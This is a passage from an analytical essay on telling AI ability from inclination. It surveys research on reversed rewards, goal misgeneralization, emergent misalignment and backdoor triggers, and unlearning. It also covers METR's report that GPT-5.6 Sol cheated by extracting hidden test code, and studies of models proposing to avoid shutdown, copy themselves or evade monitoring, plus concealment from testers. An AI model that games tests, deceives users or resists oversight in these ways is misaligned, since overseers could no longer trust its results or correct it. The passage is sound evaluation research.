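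We can see why neither sign is right by writing a very simple evaluation as

$$V = M + K$$

where $M$ is the program's lead in pieces and $K$ is the safety of its own king. To be checkmated by an unwilling opponent, it needs a high $M$ for most of the game and a low $K$ at the end. The reversed evaluation, $-M-K$, is wrong about pieces, and the original is wrong about the king. If a programmer wrote $M$ and $K$ as separate terms, she can reverse one, cap the other and keep everything else. A network that learned to evaluate positions from games played to win may not store them separately, and in that case nobody can reverse one without disturbing the other. It would have to learn from games in which both sides tried to lose.

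Blass demonstrated the method in Birchfield's discussion by playing against an opponent that chose its moves at random. He left it two connected pawns, and it checkmated him on move 65. He had guessed in 2012 that the method would also work against a program that searched for the worst move, because such a program would let him take its pieces. Another member disagreed, saying that a program playing to lose wouldn't fall into such easy traps. One game against random moves doesn't settle the disagreement. Graham Laight, also a member, suggested that a mate solver, a program built to find forced checkmates, might suit the task better than Stockfish.

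Muller's other example is Nim, where we can check the claim exactly. Two players take turns removing any number of sticks from one of several heaps. In one version, whoever takes the last stick wins, and in the other, whoever takes it loses. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the right move in both versions is to take two sticks from the heap of 3. The right moves differ only when exactly one heap has more than one stick. With heaps of 1, 1 and 5, a player who wants the last stick should take the whole heap of 5, leaving two single sticks. A player who wants to avoid it should take four from that heap, leaving three single sticks. An expert at one version would therefore need to learn only one new rule for the ending.

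Programmers have found it practical to keep the search and replace the evaluation. PyChess, a website for playing chess variants, uses one search program, Fairy-Stockfish, for all of them, and users download a separate evaluation network for each. Ivarsson, Leesment and Muusha, at Chalmers University of Technology, built a program for antichess, in which players try to lose all their pieces and must capture whenever they can. They borrowed their search method from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, but trained a new network on games of antichess. Their program could compete with intermediate opponents but not stronger ones, and they found that more training would have made the network more accurate. Antichess differs from chess in its rules as well as its goal, so the change of goal is not the only reason they needed a new network.

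### Reversing the score of a language model

A chess evaluation mostly scores the means of winning, because the search stops before the game ends. Reversing the score to make the program lose goes wrong when the same means serve both winning and losing. Reversing a score for a finished product avoids this problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes a case where researchers at OpenAI did this by accident.

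They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue pieces of text in ways that people rated highly. A second model predicted the ratings, and the training maximised

$$R = r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here $r$ is the predicted rating, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model has drifted from the kind of text it wrote before this training. $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for drift. Without this penalty, a model may find strange strings of words that the second model happens to rate highly.

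A bug in a code change reversed the sign of the reward and also the sign of the KL penalty within it. The two reversals cancelled for the penalty, so the training maximised $-r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, and the model learned to write the text that people would rate lowest while keeping to natural English. If only the reward's sign had been reversed, the training would have maximised $-r+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which rewards drift, and the model would probably have produced gibberish. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished.

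The model's command of English was as useful for the opposite goal as for the original one. The accident also supports the earlier suggestion that replacing $U$ with $-U$ leaves the facts about paperclips unchanged. To predict which texts people will like, a model has to know which ones they will dislike, so the information needed for the opposite goal was already there.

We can infer only so much from one accident that the researchers describe in a paragraph. They didn't measure how well the model wrote before and after. The penalty was also designed to protect the skill that survived, writing English. GPT-2 had learned from a large collection of web pages, so it had probably seen explicit text before. The accident is therefore no evidence that reversing a model's goal would give it a skill for which it had seen no examples.

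### Competence aimed at the wrong target

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that stay skilful in new situations but pursue something other than what their designers wanted. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in other places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they often ran past the coin.

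In training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" had always earned the same reward. Turner makes the general point that if an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Langosco and colleagues found that the problem became much less common when the coin was placed randomly in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels.

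Agents that ignored the coin in these experiments still jumped and dodged well, so those skills didn't depend on pursuing it. But the researchers never gave a trained agent a new goal. Each agent apparently pursued the same target throughout, and the designers had misidentified it. The 2 per cent figure also doesn't measure how much practice a trained agent would need to learn to fetch coins, because the researchers mixed those levels into the training from the start.

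A later experiment with another of their agents comes closer to testing redirection. This agent controlled a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, and in training the cheese was always near the top right corner. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the agent's activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They found eleven groups of activations, called channels, that tracked the cheese's location. By changing values in these channels while the network ran, they could often make the mouse head for a place they chose, as if the cheese were there. When they subtracted the pattern the cheese produced, the mouse behaved much as if there were no cheese.

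They did all this without retraining the network. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and parameters, so by their convention the same model as before controlled the mouse when it went to the new square. The mouse needed no practice to find a route there. Part of this network's goal was therefore separable from its skill, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the view that the two are tied together.

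The experimenters had only partial control, though. The network seemed to have several goals that depended on the context, including a general tendency to go to the top right, and it represented the position of the cheese in several overlapping ways. Unlike the paperclip machine, it had no single place that held the goal. All the new targets were also squares in a maze, so reaching them took the same skill the network had practised. The experiment is no evidence that anyone could redirect the network to a task other than navigation.

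### Narrow training with broad effects

A maze network has few skills it could lose and few goals that could be confused. Language models, by contrast, have learned from text about nearly everything, and recent experiments suggest that a small amount of further training on one subject can change their inclinations on subjects far from it.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and gets code with a security flaw that the reply doesn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AI should rule over humans, or gave people harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

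In one comparison, the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so practice at writing bad code was not enough to cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the original examples showed an assistant deceiving the user.

The fine-tuning examples in this experiment contained only programming, so they can't have taught GPT-4o to write fluent arguments for AI rule. It must have had that ability before the fine-tuning and not used it. Harding and Sharadin worry that fine-tuning may supply the skill it is meant to reveal, but that worry is much weaker when the training data and the test have so little in common.

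Still, writing a few sentences in favour of AI rule is easy, so the result provides little evidence about more demanding abilities. Another language model judged the answers, and the effect varied widely across models and questions. Most of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to the eight questions were not misaligned.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the causes of this unevenness. They found that a model's activations on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. So the differences between questions depend partly on the original model, not only on the new data. They also found moderate to high overlap between the changes that fine-tuning made to activations on training prompts and on evaluation prompts. We would expect this if training on a narrow task changed something that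 the model also uses elsewhere.

If so, it could be hard to change one inclination without changing the others. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules on one of the narrow tasks, hoping to find a model that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned in general. They found no strong examples, but they tested only one task, and methods other than changing the schedule might do better.

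These results suggest that the model's inclinations were tied to one another, which is a different entanglement from the one between skills and goals that this section began with. The model's skills were not closely tied to its old inclination, because it could still use its English and general knowledge after the inclination changed. But training on bad code also affected its answers about politics, which would be unexpected if habits were separate and each confined to the situations in which it was learned.

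The change also takes little training to undo. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, report that fine-tuning a misaligned model of this kind on a few hundred harmless examples restored its alignment. Both the few thousand examples used to misalign a model and the few hundred used to realign it are tiny amounts compared with what a model needs to learn English.

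### Suppressed and absent abilities

GPT-4o's ability to argue for AI rule was suppressed, meaning that the model had what it needed but its training kept it from showing the ability. An ability is absent when the model never acquired what it needs. In an ordinary test, a model with a suppressed ability may give the same answers as a model that lacks it, for instance by refusing or by getting every question wrong.

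In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from acquiring an ability. Developers usually train a model on whatever text they can collect, then train it not to discuss dangerous subjects. These researchers instead removed text related to biological threats before training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, and tested them with questions on subjects close to the dangerous ones. The models trained on filtered data did much worse, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities.

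To test whether the knowledge was missing or merely unused, they then trained the filtered models on the removed subject. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after the main training could withstand. If filtering had only made the models reluctant to answer, we would expect much less training to overcome that reluctance.

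However, the filtered models could answer questions about the subject removed from their training data when the researchers put a passage about it in the prompt. So they lacked specific knowledge, but their reading and reasoning skills were general and worked on the new subject immediately.

The test is a limited guide to absent abilities in general. The models were small by the standards of 2025, and a larger one might infer more of the filtered material from the related facts that remained. The ability to answer questions about a subject is also different from the ability to do practical work in it.

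In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget something, removes knowledge or only suppresses it. They applied unlearning to a set of facts that couldn't be inferred from one another, then retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the others. For facts the model had learned in its original training, accuracy on those left out of the retraining returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning. The retraining couldn't have taught the model these facts, so unlearning must have left most of them in place.

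Several kinds of evidence can therefore help to distinguish the two cases:

| Evidence | If the ability is suppressed | If the ability is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Results under varied prompts and conditions | Clear success under at least some of them | No better than guessing under any of them |
| Retraining on part of the subject | Unrelated parts improve too | Only what the retraining covered, or implied, improves |
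| Amount of retraining needed | Far less than for a model that never had the ability | About the same as for a model that never had it |

The evidence in the first row is easy to collect, but failing to find the right conditions looks the same as the ability being absent. Betley and colleagues trained some models to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. These models gave misaligned answers mainly when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have had little reason to suspect anything. The second row needs facts that are independent of one another. This is possible for dates and names but difficult for a practical skill, where each part tends to help with the next.

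For the third row, it helps to have a comparison model. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus did something similar with his own memory in the 1880s. When he could no longer recite a list of syllables, he learned it again and recorded how much less work it took than the first time. We can express the saving for a network as

$$S = 1 - \frac{c_{\text{model}}}{c_{\text{fresh}}}$$

where $c_{\text{model}}$ is the amount of retraining that the model needs to reach a certain standard, and $c_{\text{fresh}}$ is the amount needed by a similar model that never learned the subject. If the comparison model needs 5,000 steps and the model in question needs 50, the saving is 99 per cent, and the ability was almost certainly there before. If it needs 4,500 steps, the saving is 10 per cent, and most of the skill came from the retraining. Filtering gives researchers a way to build the comparison model, since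 they can train two models on the same data except for the subject in question. It is expensive, though, and for most commercial models nobody has built one.

### Which skills transfer, and what the rest would cost

In these experiments, the skills that transferred best were those useful for many goals. GPT-2 could still write English when its score was reversed, and so could GPT-4o when its inclinations changed. The filtered models could still read and reason about a subject missing from their training. Search works for losing at chess as well as for winning, and the maze network could find its way to squares that had never held cheese. General knowledge probably transfers well too, since facts about where things are and what destroys them don't depend on anyone's goals.

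Judgement about which means are promising, learned from experience with one goal, transferred less well. A network that has learned to evaluate positions from games played to win has learned much that is useful for losing and some that is harmful, and it may need retraining to separate the two. Specific knowledge missing from the training data has to come from elsewhere. Physical technique is probably similar, though none of these experiments tested it. The clip-making network, for example, would need practice to learn how sharp a staple should be.

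This suggests that some skills are tied to the goals they were learned for, and more so in narrow networks than in broad ones. A network trained only to make clips may have few other skills to draw on. A large language model has learned to continue text by people with nearly every goal, so it has had a kind of practice at many outcomes that its developers later train it to avoid. Its skills are therefore unlikely to be closely tied to the inclinations it acquired last.

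Since the skills that are missing can usually be learned, it is often more informative to ask how cheaply a system could come to produce an outcome than whether it can. The cost has two parts. One is the cost of changing the system's aim, and the other is the cost of supplying whatever skill and knowledge it lacks:

$$C = C_{\text{aim}} + C_{\text{skill}}$$

Changing the paperclip machine's aim to staples takes one edited line, and the machine has almost nothing new to learn. Changing the aim to malaria vaccines also takes one line, but the machine might then need thirty years of study. For GPT-4o, 6,000 training examples were enough to produce the misaligned answers. The filtered models would have needed a lot of training to reach the required standard because they lacked knowledge, whatever their inclinations. In practice, the same training often both changes a model's goals and teaches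 it skills, and it can then be hard to tell how much of the training was needed for each.

Measured in this way, whether a model has an ability depends on the resources allowed for bringing it out, and the effort required varies from person to person. Someone with the right data and a large computer might retrain the model in a day, while someone who can only type questions into a website has to rely on prompts.

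Measuring the computing time needed to make a model competent gives only an upper limit. If one method takes 100 hours, a better one might take only an hour. If every method tried fails within 10,000 hours, we know only that those methods weren't enough in that time. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't take back a model after someone finds a faster method. Some developers therefore retrain such a model themselves before release, to see how far a determined outsider might get.

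## Whether ability and inclination can be measured separately

A success rate combines how often a system tries with how often its attempts succeed, so a single rate can't separate the two. Ordinary test results therefore don't establish what a model can do, which is why some developers retrain a model before releasing it.

To learn more, a tester needs a second measurement in which either ability or inclination has changed and the other hasn't. Suppose a system that never succeeds without trying succeeds in 30 per cent of its runs, and a more insistent prompt raises this to 60 per cent only by making the system try more often. At least 60 per cent of its attempts must then succeed, so it tried in at most half of the original runs. If the new prompt also contained a useful hint, neither conclusion follows. Every way of separating ability from inclination relies on a similar assumption about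 what stayed the same.

### Codex and the buggy examples

An early attempt comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, OpenAI's language model for writing programs. It counts a model as capable of a task if the model has even a latent capacity to do it. Testers can show this capacity by getting the model to do the task through prompting, changes to its internals, or fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used. They can also show that the model does another task that requires this one.

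The paper then calls a model "intent misaligned" if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell when the user wants A and when the user wants B. Because of the last condition, a model that writes broken code is not intent misaligned if it can't tell that its user wants working code.

To apply the definition, the researchers wrote solutions to 30 programming problems, each with a subtle bug such as a single mistyped character. They then gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three solved examples. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained bugs than when they were correct, and the difference grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Codex had learned to continue text in ways that matched its training data, so it is not surprising that it followed buggy code with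 more buggy code.

Codex wrote better code when the prompt contained correct examples, which is the evidence that it could have done better with buggy ones. But the buggy examples may have confused it, leaving it unable to write good code after that prompt. The researchers thought this unlikely to be a large factor, because the training data contained plenty of poor code. They also assumed, without testing, that fine-tuning could easily teach Codex to recognise the instruction to write correct code.

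The clause about other tasks is harder to apply. People who speak grammatically must in some sense use the rules of grammar, but many can't state them. A model might likewise use a fact to make a plan and still be unable to output that fact when asked. Success at the larger task then shows only that the information is somewhere in the model, not that the model can do the smaller task on request.

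In *Call for research on evaluating alignment (funding + advice available)*, Barnes encouraged other researchers to evaluate existing models for misalignment. Barnes thought a model's overall alignment was difficult to measure, but that obvious cases of misalignment were relatively easy to demonstrate and even quantify. The Codex experiment shows why demonstrating misalignment is easier than ruling it out. One pair of prompts is enough to show that a model did worse than it could have. Finding no such gap doesn't show that a model is aligned, because a model that writes bad code under every prompt would give the same result as one that always does its best.

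### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the same problem made it impossible to give a reliable figure for a leading model's ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take people two hours, its horizon is two hours, even if it finishes each of them in five minutes.

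According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

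METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for these runs:

| Rule for runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's ability. Each rule rests on a different assumption about what would have happened if the model had tried honestly.

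Counting a cheating run as a failure is correct if the model would have failed without cheating, as it might if it cheats only when stuck. Counting the run as a success is correct if the model could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. Harding and Sharadin would discard the run, as they would any output that isn't directed at the task. Discarding it is correct if honest attempts would have succeeded about as often in the discarded runs as they did in the others.

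Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length, with 8 honest successes, 4 honest failures and 8 cases of cheating. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent if the tester discards those runs, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. If the model had made an honest attempt every time, it would have succeeded in at least 8 runs and at most 16. In general, with $h$ honest successes and $c$ cases of cheating in $n$ runs, its honest success rate $q$ over those runs satisfies

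$$\frac{h}{n} \;\le\; q \;\le\; \frac{h+c}{n}$$

The two limits differ by $c/n$, the rate of cheating. So the more often a model cheats, the less its results show about its ability to do the task honestly.

This uncertainty becomes much larger when METR converts success rates into hours. The longest tasks take people about a day, so a horizon of 71 or 270 hours is an extrapolation. If a model seems to succeed at most of the longest tasks, the results are weak evidence of how long a task would have to be for it to succeed only half the time. Discarding the cheating runs also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

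Cheating is arguably an ability too, since finding hidden source code takes skill. That skill matters to anyone worried about break-ins, but hours of human programming are the wrong unit for measuring it, because a model that copies the answer to a week-long task has not necessarily done anything as difficult as a week's work.

METR concluded that the model's ability in software and research was probably not far beyond that of other leading models. Because its own test was inconclusive, it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate of cheating depends on the set-up as well as the model.

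### A curve with two sides

Cheating was an obstacle to METR's measurement of ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues set out to measure inclinations in their own right. They begin with item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams, in which the chance of answering a question correctly is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

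Here $\theta$ is the ability of the person or system taking the test, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a$ sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. With $a=1$, it is 88 per cent when ability is two units above difficulty and 12 per cent when it is two units below. This logistic curve never falls as ability rises.

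An inclination can be too strong as well as too weak. In one of the paper's examples, a system can choose 10 dollars for certain, a 50 per cent chance of 30 dollars (worth 15 on average), or a 1 per cent chance of 500 dollars (worth 5 on average). A very cautious system takes the 10 dollars and a reckless one tries for the 500, so only a system with a moderate inclination to take risks chooses the best option, the chance of 30 dollars.

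Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$ for the inclination in question. Between them is the "ideal band", in which the system is likely to succeed. Their formula multiplies a rising logistic curve by a falling one:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta-b_l)\big)\;\sigma\big(a'(b_u-\theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'r)^{2}}, \qquad r=\frac{b_u-b_l}{2}, \qquad a'=a+e^{1/r}-1$$

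Now $\theta$ is the strength of the inclination. The first factor is small when $\theta$ is too low, and the second is small when $\theta$ is too high. In the example with the three bets, where higher numbers mean more caution, the band runs from $-3$ to $1$. Under the formula with $a=1$, a system at $-1$, the middle of the band, has a 100 per cent chance of success. The chance falls to 90 per cent at $0$, 54 per cent at the upper limit of $1$, and 17 per cent at $2$.

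The denominator keeps the highest point of the curve at 1, and the adjusted slope $a'$ keeps the chance of success near one half at the limits. Another example shows why the height matters. A system that may prefer red or blue has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue pot 101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, whereas if the blue pot holds 200, only a strong preference for red does. The acceptable range of preferences is narrower in the first case, but a system that prefers blue should choose correctly every time in both. Without the corrections, the curve would peak at only 39 per cent for a range one unit wide and 78 per cent for a range four units wide.

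The ordinary curve for ability is a limiting case of the two-sided curve for inclination. As the upper limit $b_u$ grows without bound while everything else stays fixed, the factor $\sigma(a'(b_u-\theta))$ approaches 1, because no system has too much of the inclination any more. The half-width $r$ also grows without bound, so $e^{1/r}$ approaches 1, $a'$ approaches $a$, and the denominator approaches 1. This leaves $\sigma(a(\theta-b_l))$, the logistic curve with difficulty $b_l$, so an ability behaves mathematically like an inclination that a system can't have too much of.

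This doesn't show that abilities are a kind of inclination. The pots also show that we can't tell the two apart by the shape of the curve alone. When the blue pot holds more money, success rises steadily with the preference for blue, just as it does with ability. We have to separate ability from inclination by choosing which questions to ask.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore wrote 1,412 multiple-choice questions easy enough that ability should not limit the results. The questions cover four inclinations: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. They had the language model GPT-4.1 judge the band for each question. For each system they tested, they found the value of $\theta$ that made its right and wrong answers most probable.

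They tested twelve models without special instructions and then under seven prompts that asked for inclinations ranging from one extreme to the other. In most cases, the measured inclination had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed one. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, was one of the exceptions. It still leaned towards prudence when the prompt told it to speak beyond its knowledge. The paper leaves open whether the model was unable to follow the prompt or resisted it, which is the distinction the method is meant to draw.

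Some of the estimates are also hard to believe. Llama 3.2 scored $-2.79$ on risk aversion without instructions, close to the reckless end of the scale, but only $-0.27$ when the prompt told it to seek risk unconditionally. This would mean that the instruction made the model more cautious. The second estimate is probably poor, because the fitted curve explained little of the pattern in the model's answers under that prompt.

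### What knowing both adds

If inclination matters separately from ability, using both should predict a model's results better than using ability alone. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this with 360 questions, each with a passage of text. For half of the questions, the passage did not contain the answer, and the correct response was to say so. The researchers rated each question on 18 abilities it might require and on the four inclinations. For each model, they trained a classifier to predict which questions the model would get right.

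Each classifier's score was how often it rated a question the model got right above one the model got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. Classifiers that used only the demands on ability averaged about 0.67. Adding the band for ultracrepidarianism raised the average by a little under 0.02. The classifiers were also tested on six existing benchmarks that had not been designed with inclinations in mind, including tests for university and law school admission. When a classifier had to predict results on a benchmark it had not seen in training, adding inclinations improved its score by 0.019 on average, with gains for ten of the twelve models. When it had seen other questions from the same benchmark, adding them made no clear improvement.

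These gains are small, and the classifiers used information about the questions rather than the value of $\theta$ measured for each model. The experiment therefore shows that knowing which inclinations a question calls for helps, as we would expect if inclinations affect results. It is weaker evidence that a measured value of $\theta$ carries over from one set of questions to another.

In October 2026, Romero and colleagues released questions for 28 propensities, including the need for power, altruism and Machiavellianism. They checked whether a language model that judged the band of levels for each question would agree with the band the question's generator had intended, but they had not yet used the questions to measure any AI system. Across more than 8,000 questions, the judged and intended bands matched exactly on 30.5 per cent and were within one level of each other at both ends of the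 band on 83.2 per cent. The second figure allows errors as large as the difference a question is supposed to detect, because each question is meant to distinguish two neighbouring levels on a seven-level scale.

### How much of its ability a model uses

The red-or-blue questions keep ability out of the way by being easy. Another approach is to measure the ability first and then see how much of it a model uses. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

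$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of ability} - \text{random score}}$$

A model that performs at chance scores 0, and one that makes full use of its ability scores 1. A model with limited ability can therefore score 1 and still do a task badly. A negative score means the model does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the testers have underestimated its ability.

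The difficult quantity is the score with full use of ability, which nobody can observe directly. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent. The researchers proceeded as follows:

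1. They asked the model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors.
2. They simulated the tower task by adding an error drawn from that record to the true height of each block.
3. They chose the two blocks that then appeared tallest and noted their true combined height.
4. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times, which gave the score to expect if the model measured as carefully as it had when measuring was its whole task.

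Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high. Stacking two at random gives an average height of 16 centimetres, and the tallest possible tower is 18. If the simulation predicts 17.6 for a model and its actual towers average 17.2, its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random stacking, 1.2, divided by the predicted gain, 1.6, which is 0.75. The 0.4 centimetres between the predicted height and the tallest possible tower reflects a limit on its ability.

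Most of the models did not fully use their ability. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step in a larger task than when it was the only one. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the error. A single measurement of an 8-centimetre block is typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, but the average of 16 measurements is off by only about 0.2. In one run, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking any more.

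The gap did not depend only on ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers that the researchers specified, but did no better than other models when it had to choose the towers as well as build them. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on this larger task, but performed about as well as their results on its parts predicted. The models ranked in roughly the same order on four different tasks, and when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the results reflect a fairly stable property of the models.

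The next test was whether a prompt could change Gemini 2.0 Flash's motivation. Telling the model to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with the encouraging prompt, its score was far from the predicted one.

The remaining gap might not reflect a lack of motivation, since a model could measure well and build well but be unable to keep track of a task that combines the two. Everitt and colleagues read the records of the runs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to proceed, though all of them needed a hint on some tasks. They also checked whether longer conversations alone made the models worse at measuring, and found that this didn't explain the drop.

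The method also assumes that a model tries about as hard as it can on the small tasks. If the model takes too few measurements even when measuring is its only task, the method underestimates its ability and so overestimates its goal-directedness. Training may also have given the model other aims, such as finishing quickly or keeping its answers short, and stopping after one measurement could serve those aims.

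The experiments used models from early 2025 and earlier, and only in a world of blocks. The researchers tried models that reason at length before answering, but had to leave them out because they often invented the results of their actions. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Testers can still use the method wherever a task divides into parts they can measure separately.

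Looking inside a model could help when its behaviour has several explanations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model that had to find its way to a goal on a grid. The researchers could recover a coarse map from the model's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. If an agent walks to the wrong square, reading its map gives a tester some evidence about whether the map was poor or the agent was aiming for something else.

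### One model under two instructions

A more direct way to separate inclination from ability is to keep the model the same and change only what the prompt asks for. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) does this with 76 scenarios that invite a model to avoid shutdown, copy itself, evade monitoring or do other things that would help an agent with almost any goal. Each prompt ended with one of two short instructions. One was to prioritise completing the objective and preserve the ability to act. The other was to be transparent, accept being overridden and avoid conduct such as deception and resisting shutdown. Another language model judged whether each response proposed or endorsed the conduct that the scenario invited.

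Qwen3-30B Instruct, an open-weight model trained to follow instructions, gave such responses in 81.69 per cent of cases with the first passage and 2.82 per cent with the second. The parameters were the same both times, so by Harding and Sharadin's convention it was one model with one set of abilities. Anyone who saw only the second result might think that the model could hardly produce such plans.

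Hoscilowicz didn't test the model without either passage, so the study shows how much a prompt can change the model's responses, but not how it responds by default. The responses were also only text about imaginary situations. A model that writes a plan to copy itself may be unable to carry it out, and might not try to if it had the chance.

Even here, the results depended partly on ability. The versions of Qwen3 that had no training in following instructions changed much less. For the version with 30 billion parameters, the rate fell only from 60 to 25.35 per cent. These versions are worse at doing what a prompt asks, so the smaller change doesn't show that they were more inclined towards such conduct. Larger models with the additional training had slightly lower rates under the restraining passage than smaller ones, but with so few scenarios, a difference of one percentage point is about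 one response. Hoscilowicz warns against reading anything into differences of that size.

### When each depends on the other

Ability and inclination can be measured separately even if they are correlated. The systems with the most ability may also be the most inclined to use it, but that alone is not a serious problem. Height and weight are correlated too, and we can still measure each of them. We only need some cases in which ability and inclination diverge, and GPT-4o's towers and Qwen3's two sets of responses are such cases.

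The objection is stronger if ability or inclination affects the measurement of the other. For example, a model can't exploit a bug in a test without finding it. Suppose a weak model finds a bug in 2 per cent of its runs and exploits every bug it finds, while a strong model finds one in 40 per cent of its runs and exploits a quarter of them. The weak model cheats in 2 per cent of runs and the strong one in 10 per cent, so a simple count makes the strong model look five times as inclined to cheat. But the strong model is less likely to cheat when it finds a bug.

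The remedy is to measure inclination only where the model has the ability, just as the conditional analysis measures ability only where the agent tries. Testers could show every model the same bug and record what each one does. PropensityBench, a test of dangerous inclinations, similarly gives models simulated tools so that a lack of skill can't hide a tendency. This works if a model treats a bug it is shown the same way as one it finds itself, which is another assumption about what stays the same.

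For some traits, it is unclear whether we are measuring ability or inclination. A model that always stops after one measurement might be careless or unable to work carefully. Everitt and colleagues can call this an inclination because the same models took more measurements when they had nothing else to do. If no task or prompt ever got a model to measure a block twice, we would have good reason to call it an inability. For cases in between, testers can report how much they had to change the task or prompt to make the model more careful.

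Concealment is the hardest form of dependence to deal with, because a model that is good at hiding what it does will seem to have fewer bad inclinations than it has. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating is therefore good evidence of a change in inclination only if testers have reason to think the model couldn't have hidden its cheating.

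## What assessments of dangerous capabilities can conclude

Developers and governments test AI systems for dangerous abilities to decide who should have access to them and what safeguards they need. Whether a model "can" break into a hospital's network, for example, depends partly on where the harmful goal would come from, because a user, someone who had stolen the model, and the model itself would each face different obstacles.

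### Who could supply the harmful goal

The simplest case is a user who asks for the break-in. Users can't change the model's parameters, but they can reword a request many times or split it into parts that look harmless. The relevant ability is the one in the conditional analysis, whether the model would succeed if it tried. Inclination matters too, because the model's ability is no use to a user who can't get it to try.

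Refusals offer much less protection against someone who can retrain the model. Anyone with enough computing power can retrain an open-weight model, or a private one whose parameters they have stolen. In these cases, testers need to know what the model could do after as much further training as such a person could afford, including any skills the training adds. Harding and Sharadin would call the result a new model, but the hospital faces the same danger whether or not the model counts as new.

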